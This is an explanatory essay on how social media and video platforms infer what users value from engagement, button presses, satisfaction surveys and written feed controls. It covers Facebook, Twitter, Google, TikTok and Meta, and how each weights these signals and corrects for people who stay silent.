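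Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's framing, arguing that engineers had to give the new reactions some weight. That seems fair, since a weight of one or zero would also have been a choice.

Surveys contributed to the eventual change. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that they showed users disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts. This is evidence about people who post, but only weak evidence about those who only read. Facebook also used ratings from its users to judge news outlets, and Mosseri (2018) announced in *News Feed FYI* that the feed would prioritise publications rated as trustworthy. In both cases, a small amount of explicit feedback adjusted a score that still consisted mainly of predicted behaviour.

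After Facebook set the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. These findings suggest that the weight, which the company had defended for three years, wasn't needed to keep people active.

Adjusting weights was also limited because nothing capped a post's score. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful, but a post that started with a billion points would still be at the top of the feed.

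### Twitter's "see less often" button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate from data how much each action reveals about what users value, so that nobody would have to set the weights by hand. They worked with Twitter on the notifications it sent users about tweets they might like.

The method treats value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. It estimates P(V = 1 | actions), the probability that the user values the notification given everything they did with it. Twitter could rank notifications by this probability instead of a weighted sum.

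The designer can't infer V from records of clicks and replies alone, because people could produce the same records by clicking on things they valued or on things that annoyed them. The designer has to assume what at least one action means, and Milli, Belli and Hardt call this action the anchor. They chose a rarely used control labelled "See less often" and assumed that nobody who presses it values the notification, so P(V = 1 | press) = 0. Liking a tweet would have been a riskier anchor, since people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

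The next step is to draw a causal network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. A user can click a notification in the app's notifications tab or open it from the phone's home screen. They can then like, retweet, quote or reply to the tweet, follow a link, watch a video or linger, so clicking and opening each have arrows to all of these. V has an arrow to every action except viewing the notifications tab, which people do for many other reasons. Viewing the tab, clicking and opening also each have an arrow to the button.

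The inference requires three things of the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, the chance of a press must differ between notifications they value and notifications they don't.
- The button must have no arrows leading out of it. This is plausible because a press is usually the last thing a user does with a notification.
- Once a user has pressed, knowing whether they clicked or opened first must reveal nothing more about V. If nobody who presses values the notification, this holds automatically.

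Milli, Belli and Hardt also had to estimate how often people click on notifications they do not value. To do this, they used a batch of notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued none of these notifications, but valued half of those the algorithm chose. They call this step a heuristic that needs care.

In an invented example, the algorithm chooses 100,000 notifications, of which 50,000 are assumed to be unwanted. Users clicked on 10% of the random batch, so they should have clicked on about 5,000 of the unwanted notifications. They clicked 15,000 times on the notifications the algorithm chose, and pressed the button after 250 of those clicks.

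1. The 5,000 unwanted clicks led to 250 presses, a rate of 5%. Each press after a click therefore stands for 20 unwanted notifications.
2. Of the 15,000 clicks, 5,000 were unwanted, so a click implies a 67% chance that the user valued the notification.
3. Suppose 800 of the clicks led to a retweet, and two of those users also pressed the button. Their presses stand for 40 unwanted notifications, so a retweet implies a 95% chance of value.

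This resembles inverse propensity weighting, with each press counting for all the people who disliked a notification and said nothing.

The arrows to the button turned out to be essential. Suppose users pressed the button 500 times, for 1% of the unwanted notifications. A model that ignored the link between clicking and pressing would apply this 1% to clicked notifications too, and conclude that the 250 presses that followed clicks represented 25,000 unwanted clicks, when there were only 15,000 clicks. Milli, Belli and Hardt got a similarly impossible result from their simplest network, which estimated the probability of value after a click as −1.19.

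They fitted the full network to three days of data covering millions of users:

| Action | Probability that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Click | 0.65 |
| Watch a video | 0.77 |
| Follow a link | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.93 |
| Like | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.96 |
| Linger more than 20 seconds | 0.99 |
| Quote | 1.00 |

The network also captured combinations of behaviors that a weighted sum would miss. Spending a long time in the app implied a 91% chance that the user valued the notification if they had entered the app by opening it, but only 64% if they had clicked on it in the notifications tab, because they were already in the app. Twitter could refit the network as habits changed. For example, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of value when videos began to play automatically.

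The figure for quoting depends heavily on the anchor. A probability of 1.00 suggests that practically nobody quoted a tweet and then pressed the button. But people also quote tweets to mock them, and someone who enjoys the mockery has no reason to ask for fewer such tweets. Angry replies raise the same problem.

### If the people who press are different

The method estimates what everyone dislikes from the few people who press the button. It accounts for people pressing more often after a click, but not for some people being more willing to press than others.

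Suppose the 5,000 unwanted clicks in the example came equally from experienced users and newcomers. Experienced users press the button after 9% of their unwanted clicks. Newcomers, many of whom haven't noticed the button, press it after 1%. The average is still 5%, so the method counts each press as 20 unwanted notifications. Now suppose each group watches 1,000 videos, half of which are unwanted.

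| | Unwanted videos | Presses | Unwanted videos the method infers | Inferred chance of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 500 | 45 | 900 | 10% |
| Newcomers | 500 | 5 | 100 | 90% |

The right answer for both groups is 50%. If both groups watch videos equally often, the errors cancel and the estimate for video as a whole is correct. If mainly newcomers watch videos, the method overvalues video, and the platform will send out more videos that newcomers don't want. The errors also would not cancel for particular topics, because a topic that only newcomers dislike would draw hardly any presses.

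A platform could estimate a separate press rate for each group, but it would then have to assume how many notifications each group values. Milli, Belli and Hardt recommend testing such a measure against survey answers. Their own evaluation checked only whether the relations between the actions looked sensible, so it is still unclear how much the people who press differ from everyone else.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

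The 2025 audit of Twitter's ranking asked users directly. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without having seen either feed.

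The differences below are in standard deviations, which express each effect relative to the normal spread of answers. A positive number means a higher value in the algorithmic feed.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
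| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, and engagement was a somewhat useful proxy, but it failed on politics. Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so a team that looked only at time spent would have missed this problem.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that the feed on X, formerly Twitter, amplified content at odds with many users' own values, especially Democrats'. The paper suggests that Democrats may have replied to posts they opposed, and that the algorithm may then have shown them more such posts because of those replies. The data fit this explanation, but no causal test has been done yet.

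Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less partisan and hostile, mostly because it dropped tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

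There were only three possible scores, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and users saw no more of their own side than in the other feeds. This small editorial rule, applied only where users had expressed no preference, achieved much of what ranking by stated preferences alone had not.

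The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. More importantly, every participant rated every tweet, so the experiment shows what a platform might do if it had a full set of answers.

### Chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how behaviour could mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

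Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item, and with probability *p* it moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Each item it wants has an average value of *v*, and each item of either kind uses up time worth *W*. Then, on average,

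session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they watched because they couldn't stop. For example, let *v* be 1.6 and *W* be 1.

| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
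| Harder to stop (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (*q* = 0.875, *p* = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

Two changes to the feed each raise the session from five items to eight. One eliminates the user's benefit and the other increases it by more than half, but a platform that records only session length can't distinguish between them. If the platform makes the feed any harder to stop than in the second row, the reflective self will decide not to visit at all, and engagement will drop suddenly from eight items to none.

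Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing benefit if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it has roughly equal value. They suggest using surveys to check whether a given platform meets these conditions. If people who stay longer report being happier, the platform can rely more on engagement, and if they report being less happy, it should rely on it less. This takes far fewer answers than ranking every item by survey, which matters because few users answer surveys. A 2018 news report that they cite put the number of people opting in to Facebook's surveys at "tens of thousands" a week, on a service with about two billion users.

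Surveys can mislead too. Participants in the Twitter audit may have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets, and their stated preferences favoured their own political side. Asking people how much of their time online they regret is also flawed, because someone who never visits has no time to regret. Surveys also miss people who don't answer, which Google and TikTok have had to correct for in their satisfaction surveys. Written controls, such as those Meta introduced in 2026, cover only the wishes of people who use them.

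The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a decision about which of a single user's selves has standing. Most people would probably agree with it in the case of the chips. It's less obvious for someone who says in a survey that they want more foreign news and then happily watches football, because the survey answer may describe the person they would like to be.

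Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking how many users return, which doesn't require asking them anything. If sessions get longer while fewer users return, the feed is probably becoming harder to stop using but less valuable to them. This signal gives silent users some influence, but only when they are unhappy enough to leave.

### How a few commenters influence everyone else

So far each action has counted as evidence about the person who took it. Donati and Song (2026) show in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* that comments also change what other people do. They worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organization. They first paid to show its posts to about 135,000 Facebook users to collect real comments.

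The people who commented were a small and unrepresentative group. For every 1,000 people reached in conservative areas, about 13 left a comment and 75 left a like or other reaction. Most reactions were supportive, but most comments were hostile. At Facebook's original point values, 13 significant comments would earn 390 points, more than the 375 that 75 reactions would earn if every one were a five-point emoji. Liberal areas had fewer comments and more reactions, but about 55% of the comments there still leaned conservative.

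In the main experiment, Donati and Song showed posts about environmental justice to 1,054,015 other users through 72 advertisements. They randomly assigned users in each of 18 groups of ZIP codes to one of four versions of the post. One had no visible comments, and the others had two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Software hid new comments as they arrived so participants couldn't influence each other.

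| | No comments | Effect of supportive comments | Effect of opposing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the post | 0.254% | +0.049 points | +0.048 points |
| Reacted, commented or shared | 0.020% | −0.003 (not significant) | +0.009 points |
| Clicked the link | 0.228% | +0.003 (not significant) | +0.034 points |

Users could not see what the comments said until they opened the post, and both kinds of comment made them equally likely to open it. After that, only the opposing comments had a clear effect, raising reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and link clicks by about 15%. The absolute increases were small, at roughly nine extra interactions and 34 extra clicks per 100,000 people. Most of the extra interactions supported the post, perhaps because its supporters wanted to answer the critics.

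A separate survey experiment with 3,868 people measured how the comments affected opinions. Opposing comments lowered the share of participants willing to donate any lottery winnings to the organization by 5.3 percentage points, from 73%. They also moved attitudes away from the organization's position by 0.12 standard deviations. Supportive comments had no significant effect on either.

An engagement-based ranking would therefore tend to rank a post higher for having two hostile comments, because they prompt other people to click and react, even though they reduce support for the post's message. The commenters affect the ranking through both their own actions and the actions they provoke. Donati and Song didn't test the ranking itself, because they paid for the posts to reach as many people as possible. All the posts took a progressive position on one issue, so the results can't separate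 the effect of disagreement from the effect of conservative comments.

One response is to give the most active users less weight. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test of a feed that moved "super-posters" down, which researchers compared with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one. They analyzed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. But the researchers had also designed it to show fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from moving super-posters down.

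## Google and TikTok: satisfaction surveys that few people answer

Google, TikTok and several other companies use a model to predict the missing answers to satisfaction surveys, and they include these predictions in the ranking score. In the Google system described below, users answer about one survey in fifty, so nearly all of its satisfaction scores are predictions. Their accuracy depends on why users did not answer the other surveys.

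### Ratings of random songs

Early work on collaborative filtering generally assumed that ratings were missing at random. Under this assumption, whether a rating is missing may depend on things the system can observe, such as the user's age, but not on what the rating would have been.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first appeared in 2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tested the assumption on an online radio service. They asked users to rate randomly chosen songs and compared these ratings with the ones users had given to songs they chose themselves. The two sets had markedly different properties. Many users also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

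The service was Yahoo's LaunchCast. Slides by Marlin (2009) for *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* explain why random songs were needed. Developers usually test a model by hiding some of the ratings they have and checking how well it predicts them. If people mostly rate songs they like, the hidden ratings have the same bias as the ones used for training, so the two biases cancel and the test doesn't reveal the problem.

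In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues showed how badly such a test can go wrong. They took a table of film ratings, filled in every blank so that they had a full set of ratings to treat as the true ones, and then hid about 95% of them. Four- and five-star ratings were 64 times as likely to stay visible as one-star ratings. They then scored two sets of predictions that were correct except for some films wrongly given five stars. The true rating for those films was one star in the first set and four stars in the second.

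| Films wrongly given five stars | True average error | Error on visible ratings | Error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

A developer who looked only at the visible ratings would have picked the first set, in which the user hated half of the films predicted to get five stars.

The last column uses inverse propensity weighting:

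estimated error = (sum of [error ÷ chance that the rating is visible]) ÷ number of user-item pairs

The sum covers only the visible ratings. The estimate is correct on average if every rating has some chance of appearing and the designer knows those chances. If the designer thinks one kind of rating is twice as likely to appear as it is, those ratings get half the weight they should.

On a real platform nobody knows the chances, and Schnabel and colleagues tried two ways of estimating them. One uses Bayes' rule:

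P(rated | *r* stars) = P(*r* stars | rated) × P(rated) ÷ P(*r* stars)

Any platform can count the first two quantities on the right. The third is the share of all user-item pairs, rated or not, in which the user's opinion of the item is *r* stars. Estimating it takes a sample of ratings for random items. For the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700, for this purpose. The other way to estimate the chance of a rating is to predict it from known features, such as the user's age or whether the shop promoted the item. This needs no random sample, but it assumes that the features account for any link between what users think of an item and whether they rate it.

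With the first method, the average squared error on randomly chosen Yahoo songs fell from 1.891 to 0.989. Schnabel and colleagues tried the second on 290 people who shopped for a coat in a mock online store, and the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The data sets differ in other ways too, so the gap may not be due to the methods alone. Although the Yahoo songs were random, the people who rated them were all willing to take a survey.

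### Google's two predictions

Google researchers used the same weighting to account for users who ignore surveys. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a large commercial recommender that surveys all users at the same rate about an item they recently consumed, asking them to rate it. Users answered roughly 2% of the surveys.

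Response rates rose with satisfaction scores. People who don't answer leave no score, so this presumably means that the kinds of survey that got higher scores also got more answers. We can't tell from this whether satisfied people are more likely to reply than dissatisfied people who look identical to the system.

A model trained on the answers alone learns most about the users and items that get the most answers, and is likely to make larger errors about the rest. Christakopoulou and colleagues wanted it to work equally well for everyone, so they built a neural network with two outputs, or heads:

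- The satisfaction head predicts the survey score. It trains only on surveys that users answered.
- The response head predicts whether the user will answer. It trains on every survey the system showed.

Both heads start from the same description of the user (such as recent activity, favourite topics and location), the item (such as topic, age and popularity) and the context (such as the device and time of day). The response head's predictions then set the weights for the satisfaction head:

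satisfaction loss = sum over answered surveys of (prediction error ÷ predicted chance of an answer)

Training minimizes this loss. A mistake about a user with a 1% chance of answering adds four times as much to the loss as the same mistake about a user with a 4% chance.

The response head was hard to train because a model can be right 98% of the time by predicting that nobody will answer. Christakopoulou and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to match the real response rate. A predicted 50% chance of an answer in the balanced data becomes about 2% after rescaling. With this method, the head learned much faster and better distinguished answered surveys from unanswered ones.

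Very small chances of answering cause another problem. A reply from someone with a 0.1% chance would count 1,000 times, so one accidental tap could distort the model. The team therefore limited the weights, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted chances as bounds. If those were 1% and 3%, every weight would lie between 33 and 100, and that reply would count 100 times instead of 1,000. This gave good results, but it leaves the users least likely to answer with less influence than the theory of weighting would give them.

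On past data, the new model made smaller errors about users who were unlikely to answer and did no worse on the others. In a live test, the team sorted random buckets of users into six groups by response rate and compared the new model with the old. Unsatisfying engagement fell in nearly every group, most of all among users who seldom answered. It rose slightly in the group with the highest response rate, where users answered between 2.6% and 4.8% of surveys.

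That group had supplied a disproportionate share of the training data, and the weights reduced its influence. Christakopoulou and colleagues consider the loss small compared with the gains elsewhere. A designer who adds up everyone's utility would agree, but one who requires that no group be worse off would have to reject the change. Sorting random buckets also only roughly separates keen respondents from reluctant ones, and even the top group ignored more than 95% of its surveys.

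### TikTok's surveys

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a similar system at TikTok in *USM*, which they revised in 2025. TikTok shows two main surveys between videos. The satisfaction survey asks whether the user liked a recent video, with the options "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. Users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason, such as sexually suggestive, hateful, violent or uninteresting content.

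These questions ask for different kinds of judgment. A user who says they don't like a video is talking about their own feed, while a user who calls it unsuitable for TikTok may want nobody to see it. The system treats the answers alike. It predicts how likely each user is to choose each answer, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds the results to the video's ranking score. The score also includes predicted likes and follows, and the user gets the eight to ten videos with the highest scores. Yu and colleagues say only that each weight is a real number. They don't explain how TikTok chooses the weights, which determine how much influence the surveys have relative to likes and follows.

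To correct for unanswered surveys, TikTok trains a separate "survey-submit" model that predicts whether a user will answer. One of the model's most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. TikTok weights each answer using these predictions, as Google does.

TikTok also has survey answers for less than one ten-thousandth of all video views. It therefore trains a "teacher" model on the real answers, uses it to predict an answer for every view, and trains a "student" model on those predictions. The student has far more examples to train on, but they all derive from the same small set of answers.

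Yu and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a random example with the predicted answer higher than a random example without it. Guessing would give 0.5. For the quarter of cases in which the user was least likely to answer, weighting raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.855 on the satisfaction survey and from 0.67 to 0.70 on the suitability survey. But the test could use only answered surveys, so it includes reluctant users only when they replied and leaves out people who never reply.

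In live tests of the weighted model, the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%, and the share that called one sexual fell by 1.44%. When Yu and colleagues also weighted the answers used to measure the result, the drop in "sexual" answers grew to 3.9%. If the weights are right, people who seldom answer surveys benefited most. After TikTok launched the full system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%.

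The drops in reports and dislikes are useful evidence because they don't come from the surveys. But they reflect another minority of users, since few people find and use these options.

### When satisfied people answer more often

Both companies predict how likely a user is to answer a survey from what they know about the user, the item and the situation. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 people for whom this information is identical, and half of them are satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied people and 1% of the others reply, the platform gets 20 answers.

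| | Surveyed | Answers | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 500 | 15 | 750 |
| Not satisfied | 500 | 5 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

The answers suggest that 75% of people are satisfied. The response model correctly estimates that 2% of these people reply, so every answer gets the same weight of 50 and the estimate stays at 75%. Testing the estimate on more answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because about 75% of those would be positive too.

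Features related to satisfaction help only partly. Suppose 500 of the people visit daily and 80% of them are satisfied, while the other 500 visit occasionally and 20% of them are satisfied. With the same 3% and 1% response rates, the platform gets 13 answers from daily visitors, 12 positive, and 7 from occasional visitors, 3 positive. Weighting each group up to its true size lowers the estimate from 75% to 68%, still far above the correct 50%.

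The right weights would be 33 for a satisfied answer and 100 for a dissatisfied one, since 15 ÷ 0.03 and 5 ÷ 0.01 both equal 500. But to calculate the two response rates, the platform would need to know how many of the people it surveyed were satisfied, which the survey was meant to measure. Bayes' rule requires the same information, which Schnabel and colleagues could get only because they had a random sample.

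Without such a sample, the platform could at least report how much depends on the assumption. The same 20 answers fit all of these cases:

| Satisfied people's chance of replying, compared with others' | Share who are satisfied |
|---|---|
| One third as high | 90% |
| The same | 75% |
| Three times as high | 50% |
| Ten times as high | 23% |

The platform could also follow up with some of the people who didn't reply. In the example, 485 of those 980 people are satisfied. If the platform picked 100 of the 980 at random and got nearly all of them to answer, it would learn that about 49% of the group was satisfied, give or take ten points, which would be enough to show that the 75% figure was wrong.

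### Customers who left without rating

Some evidence suggests that silent users can be much less satisfied than those who answer. In *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, Park, Cha and Rhim (2018) studied about 167,000 online chats between Samsung's customer service agents and people with phone problems. Each chat ended with a request for a rating from one to five stars. Customers rated 16.2% of the chats, and 20.3% of those ratings were one or two stars, which Park and colleagues counted as dissatisfaction.

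A neural network trained on the rated chats learned to recognise dissatisfied customers from the words and the pauses between messages. It classified 54.5% of customers in the unrated chats as dissatisfied. Across both groups, about 49% of customers would then be dissatisfied, more than twice the share in the survey.

The network flags some satisfied customers by mistake, so 54.5% and 20.3% aren't directly comparable. Its published accuracy implies it catches about 83% of dissatisfied customers and wrongly flags about 20% of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 33% of the customers who left ratings. The gap between the groups is smaller than it first looks, but still large. If the network makes errors at the same rates on unrated chats, correcting for them leaves the estimate for those customers at about 55%.

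That condition is hard to check. Three people read 100 of the unrated chats and judged whether each customer was dissatisfied. Their majority verdicts agreed with the network at only 0.296, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three readers agreed with one another at 0.508. Park and colleagues accept that the predictions need more validation. The network also learned to detect dissatisfaction from the chats of people who leave ratings. A customer who closes the window as soon as the phone works again may leave much the same record as one who gives up.

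A low response rate isn't a reliable sign of unhappiness. In India, Canada and the United Kingdom, customers rated only 1% to 3% of chats, but their scores were similar to those in the United States. In most recommender systems, it would be even harder to tell whether people who don't respond are unhappy, because someone who scrolls past a video leaves no text explaining why.

### Comparing two versions by survey

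Companies also use satisfaction surveys to decide whether a change was an improvement. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare the results. Randomization makes the two groups alike, but the people who answer the survey in each group can still differ, because the version can affect who replies.

In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) simulated a test of two versions of a product that satisfied users equally. About 15% of users answered the survey under the new version and 9% under the old. Among those who answered, satisfaction was seven percentage points higher with the new version, so a company that compared the answers directly would have launched it even though it satisfied users no better than the old one.

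They ran the simulation 5,000 times with 10,000 users each, and tried several corrections. The true difference was always zero, so any difference is an error:

| Method | Average error over all tests (points) | Typical error in one test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answers directly | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Predict the missing answers | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 |

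Adversarial balancing chooses weights that make it hard for a classifier to tell the respondents from the whole group. Predicting the missing answers gave estimates that were almost exactly right on average, but the estimate for a typical single test was still off by about six points. Each test had only about 750 answers from one version and 450 from the other, so the predictions were noisy.

Weighting removed only a fifth of the error, even though Yildiz and colleagues made the problem easier than it would be in practice. They gave the methods in the table every variable that affected both satisfaction and response, so the answers were missing at random. When the methods had only distorted versions of those variables, the typical error from predicting missing answers rose to about ten points. This is one simulation, and weighting might do better with other data or more answers.

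Yildiz and colleagues also tried to answer the narrower question of how the new version affected the people who used it and answered the survey. When all the relevant variables were visible, weighting cut the average error to 0.8 points. When those variables were distorted, the average error was 33 points in the opposite direction, possibly because a few users got enormous weights, which Google's limits were meant to prevent. Even a perfect answer to this question would not take into account anyone who ignored the survey.

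### Surveys in newer systems

Three publications describe survey-based ranking on other video feeds. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) covers a survey about interests. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, reports on a survey about whether people intend to come back.

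| | What users say | When they see the survey | Correction for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether they are satisfied with the video | After seven seconds or half the video | None described |
| Meta | How well the video matches their interests | In randomly chosen viewing sessions | Weights for sampling and non-response |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | How likely they are to return for similar posts | At random, even after a skipped video | Weights based on age, region, time on the platform and activity |

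The timing affects whose opinions the survey can record. A user who swipes away after two seconds probably dislikes the video, but never sees the survey under the first design.

Li and colleagues show the survey on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys, so fewer than one view in 10,000 gets an answer. In ordinary training, the behavioural data would overwhelm these answers, so the team gave them a small separate set of parameters. The main model can use the output of these parameters but cannot change them. An extra training term then pushes the main ranking towards videos that users called satisfying and away from those they called unsatisfying. The designers set the strength of this term, so they decide how much behaviour a survey answer can outweigh.

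In a seven-day live test on two parts of the service, the satisfied share of answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and the dissatisfied share fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. But the share of surveys that received a positive or negative answer also rose, by 1.6% and 1.7%. If all the extra answers came from satisfied people, that alone would have lowered the dissatisfied share by about 1.6%, more than the actual drop in either part. Time spent in the app also rose, but it is one of the proxies that the survey was meant to improve on.

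Later work uses the method as a baseline, including in live tests in *DrEM* (2026). *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats the survey answers as a reliable approximation of satisfaction and uses them to measure bias in behavioural signals. The answers may well be better evidence than watch time, but they come from the small minority of users who reply, and they concern videos those users had already chosen to keep watching.

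Meta used its survey to check the rule that Facebook Reels had relied on to infer people's interests. Users confirmed only 48.3% of the videos that the rule marked as matches. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Meta lists biased survey sampling and users with little history as problems it still has to address. The model has almost no data on users with little history who also ignore surveys.

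Bakhshi and colleagues collected nearly 200,000 answers to three questions in 18 countries. Besides the question about returning, they asked whether a video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth their time. They weighted the respondents until they closely resembled everyone surveyed on every chosen trait. The 1,000 people in the earlier example would pass this check too, because the satisfied and dissatisfied ones had the same traits.

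They then tested how much each answer helped predict whether the user would come back the next day. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while neither of the other two questions made a significant difference. For users with little history, the same answer raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

Meta's ranking system now predicts this answer for users who haven't given it. The version that Bakhshi and colleagues tested boosted videos whose predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76% and penalized those below 38%. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

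A company that chooses a survey question because it predicts return visits builds its own interest in retention into the measurement. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to use surveys to learn when people use a feed that doesn't benefit them, and "worth your time" comes closer to measuring that. People may well return to a feed they consider a waste of time, and could truthfully say in a survey that they expect to, so the question's failure to predict next-day visits doesn't make it a worse measure of value.

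## Feed controls and defaults: Meta's settings and the EU's Digital Services Act

A feed control lets users tell a platform what they want without waiting for a survey. People who never open it keep the company's default settings. In 2026 Meta made its controls easier to use, while a Dutch court and European campaigners addressed how easy such controls must legally be to use.

### Requests in the user's own words

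Facebook's Your Algorithm control shows each user a list of topics the system has inferred from their activity. In October 2026 the company added a way to change the list in plain language. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can add or remove topics or type a request to a chatbot, and that the main feed and Reels respond immediately. Someone who marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested" may also get a follow-up question, which they can answer in their own words.

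Meta's other apps have similar controls. Instagram tested Your Algorithm on Reels in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Threads users can post a public request addressed to "Dear Algo", which changes their feed for three days. They can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Reposting lets people who don't know what to ask for copy someone else's preference.

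Meta says that large language models interpret a user's written request, and that its ranking systems combine it with existing signals such as what the user watches. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, notes that the announcement gives no formula for how much a written preference counts. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's engineers, a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.

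A hypothetical example shows why the formula matters. A user asks for fewer disaster videos, and the system subtracts 0.12 from the score of each one. Then a flood hits a nearby town, and the user spends a week watching every clip about it.

| | Disaster video | Local news story |
|---|---|---|
| Score from predicted behaviour | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| After the request | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| After a week of flood coverage | 0.24 | 0.22 |

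*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) argues that when a user explicitly pauses or removes a topic, the instruction should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. For example, a platform shouldn't move disaster videos back to the top of the feed while a request to pause them is still in force. A softer "show less" request could keep adapting to the user's behaviour.

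A platform might object that requests go out of date and that few people remember to cancel them. Threads addresses this with a three-day limit, so users know when their request will expire. Some of Meta's controls also work more like rules than like evidence of what users want, such as the setting listed in Meta's *User Control* that hides posts containing particular words or emojis.

Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 of that year it would also use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize posts and advertisements. People may express an interest in these interactions without asking to see posts about it, for example when they ask the chatbot about a friend's illness.

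### How much a description can tell a recommender

Written preferences could help most with new users, whose behaviour a platform has hardly seen. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) describes a study in which people wrote at least 150 characters about the kinds of films they liked and at least 150 about the kinds they disliked, then named five films they liked and five they disliked. The paper reports that language models made competitive recommendations from this small amount of information.

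*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) points out that people form preferences about the features of items rather than the items themselves. A viewer who hates jump scares can say so in a few words, but a model given only ratings would need many rated horror films to distinguish that from a dislike of horror.

A language model might also infer a user's tastes from their past reviews, but this could only work for users who have written some, and people who never give star ratings are unlikely to have written reviews. Asking everyone for a description, as the 2023 researchers did, would remove the need for past reviews, but users would still have to respond.

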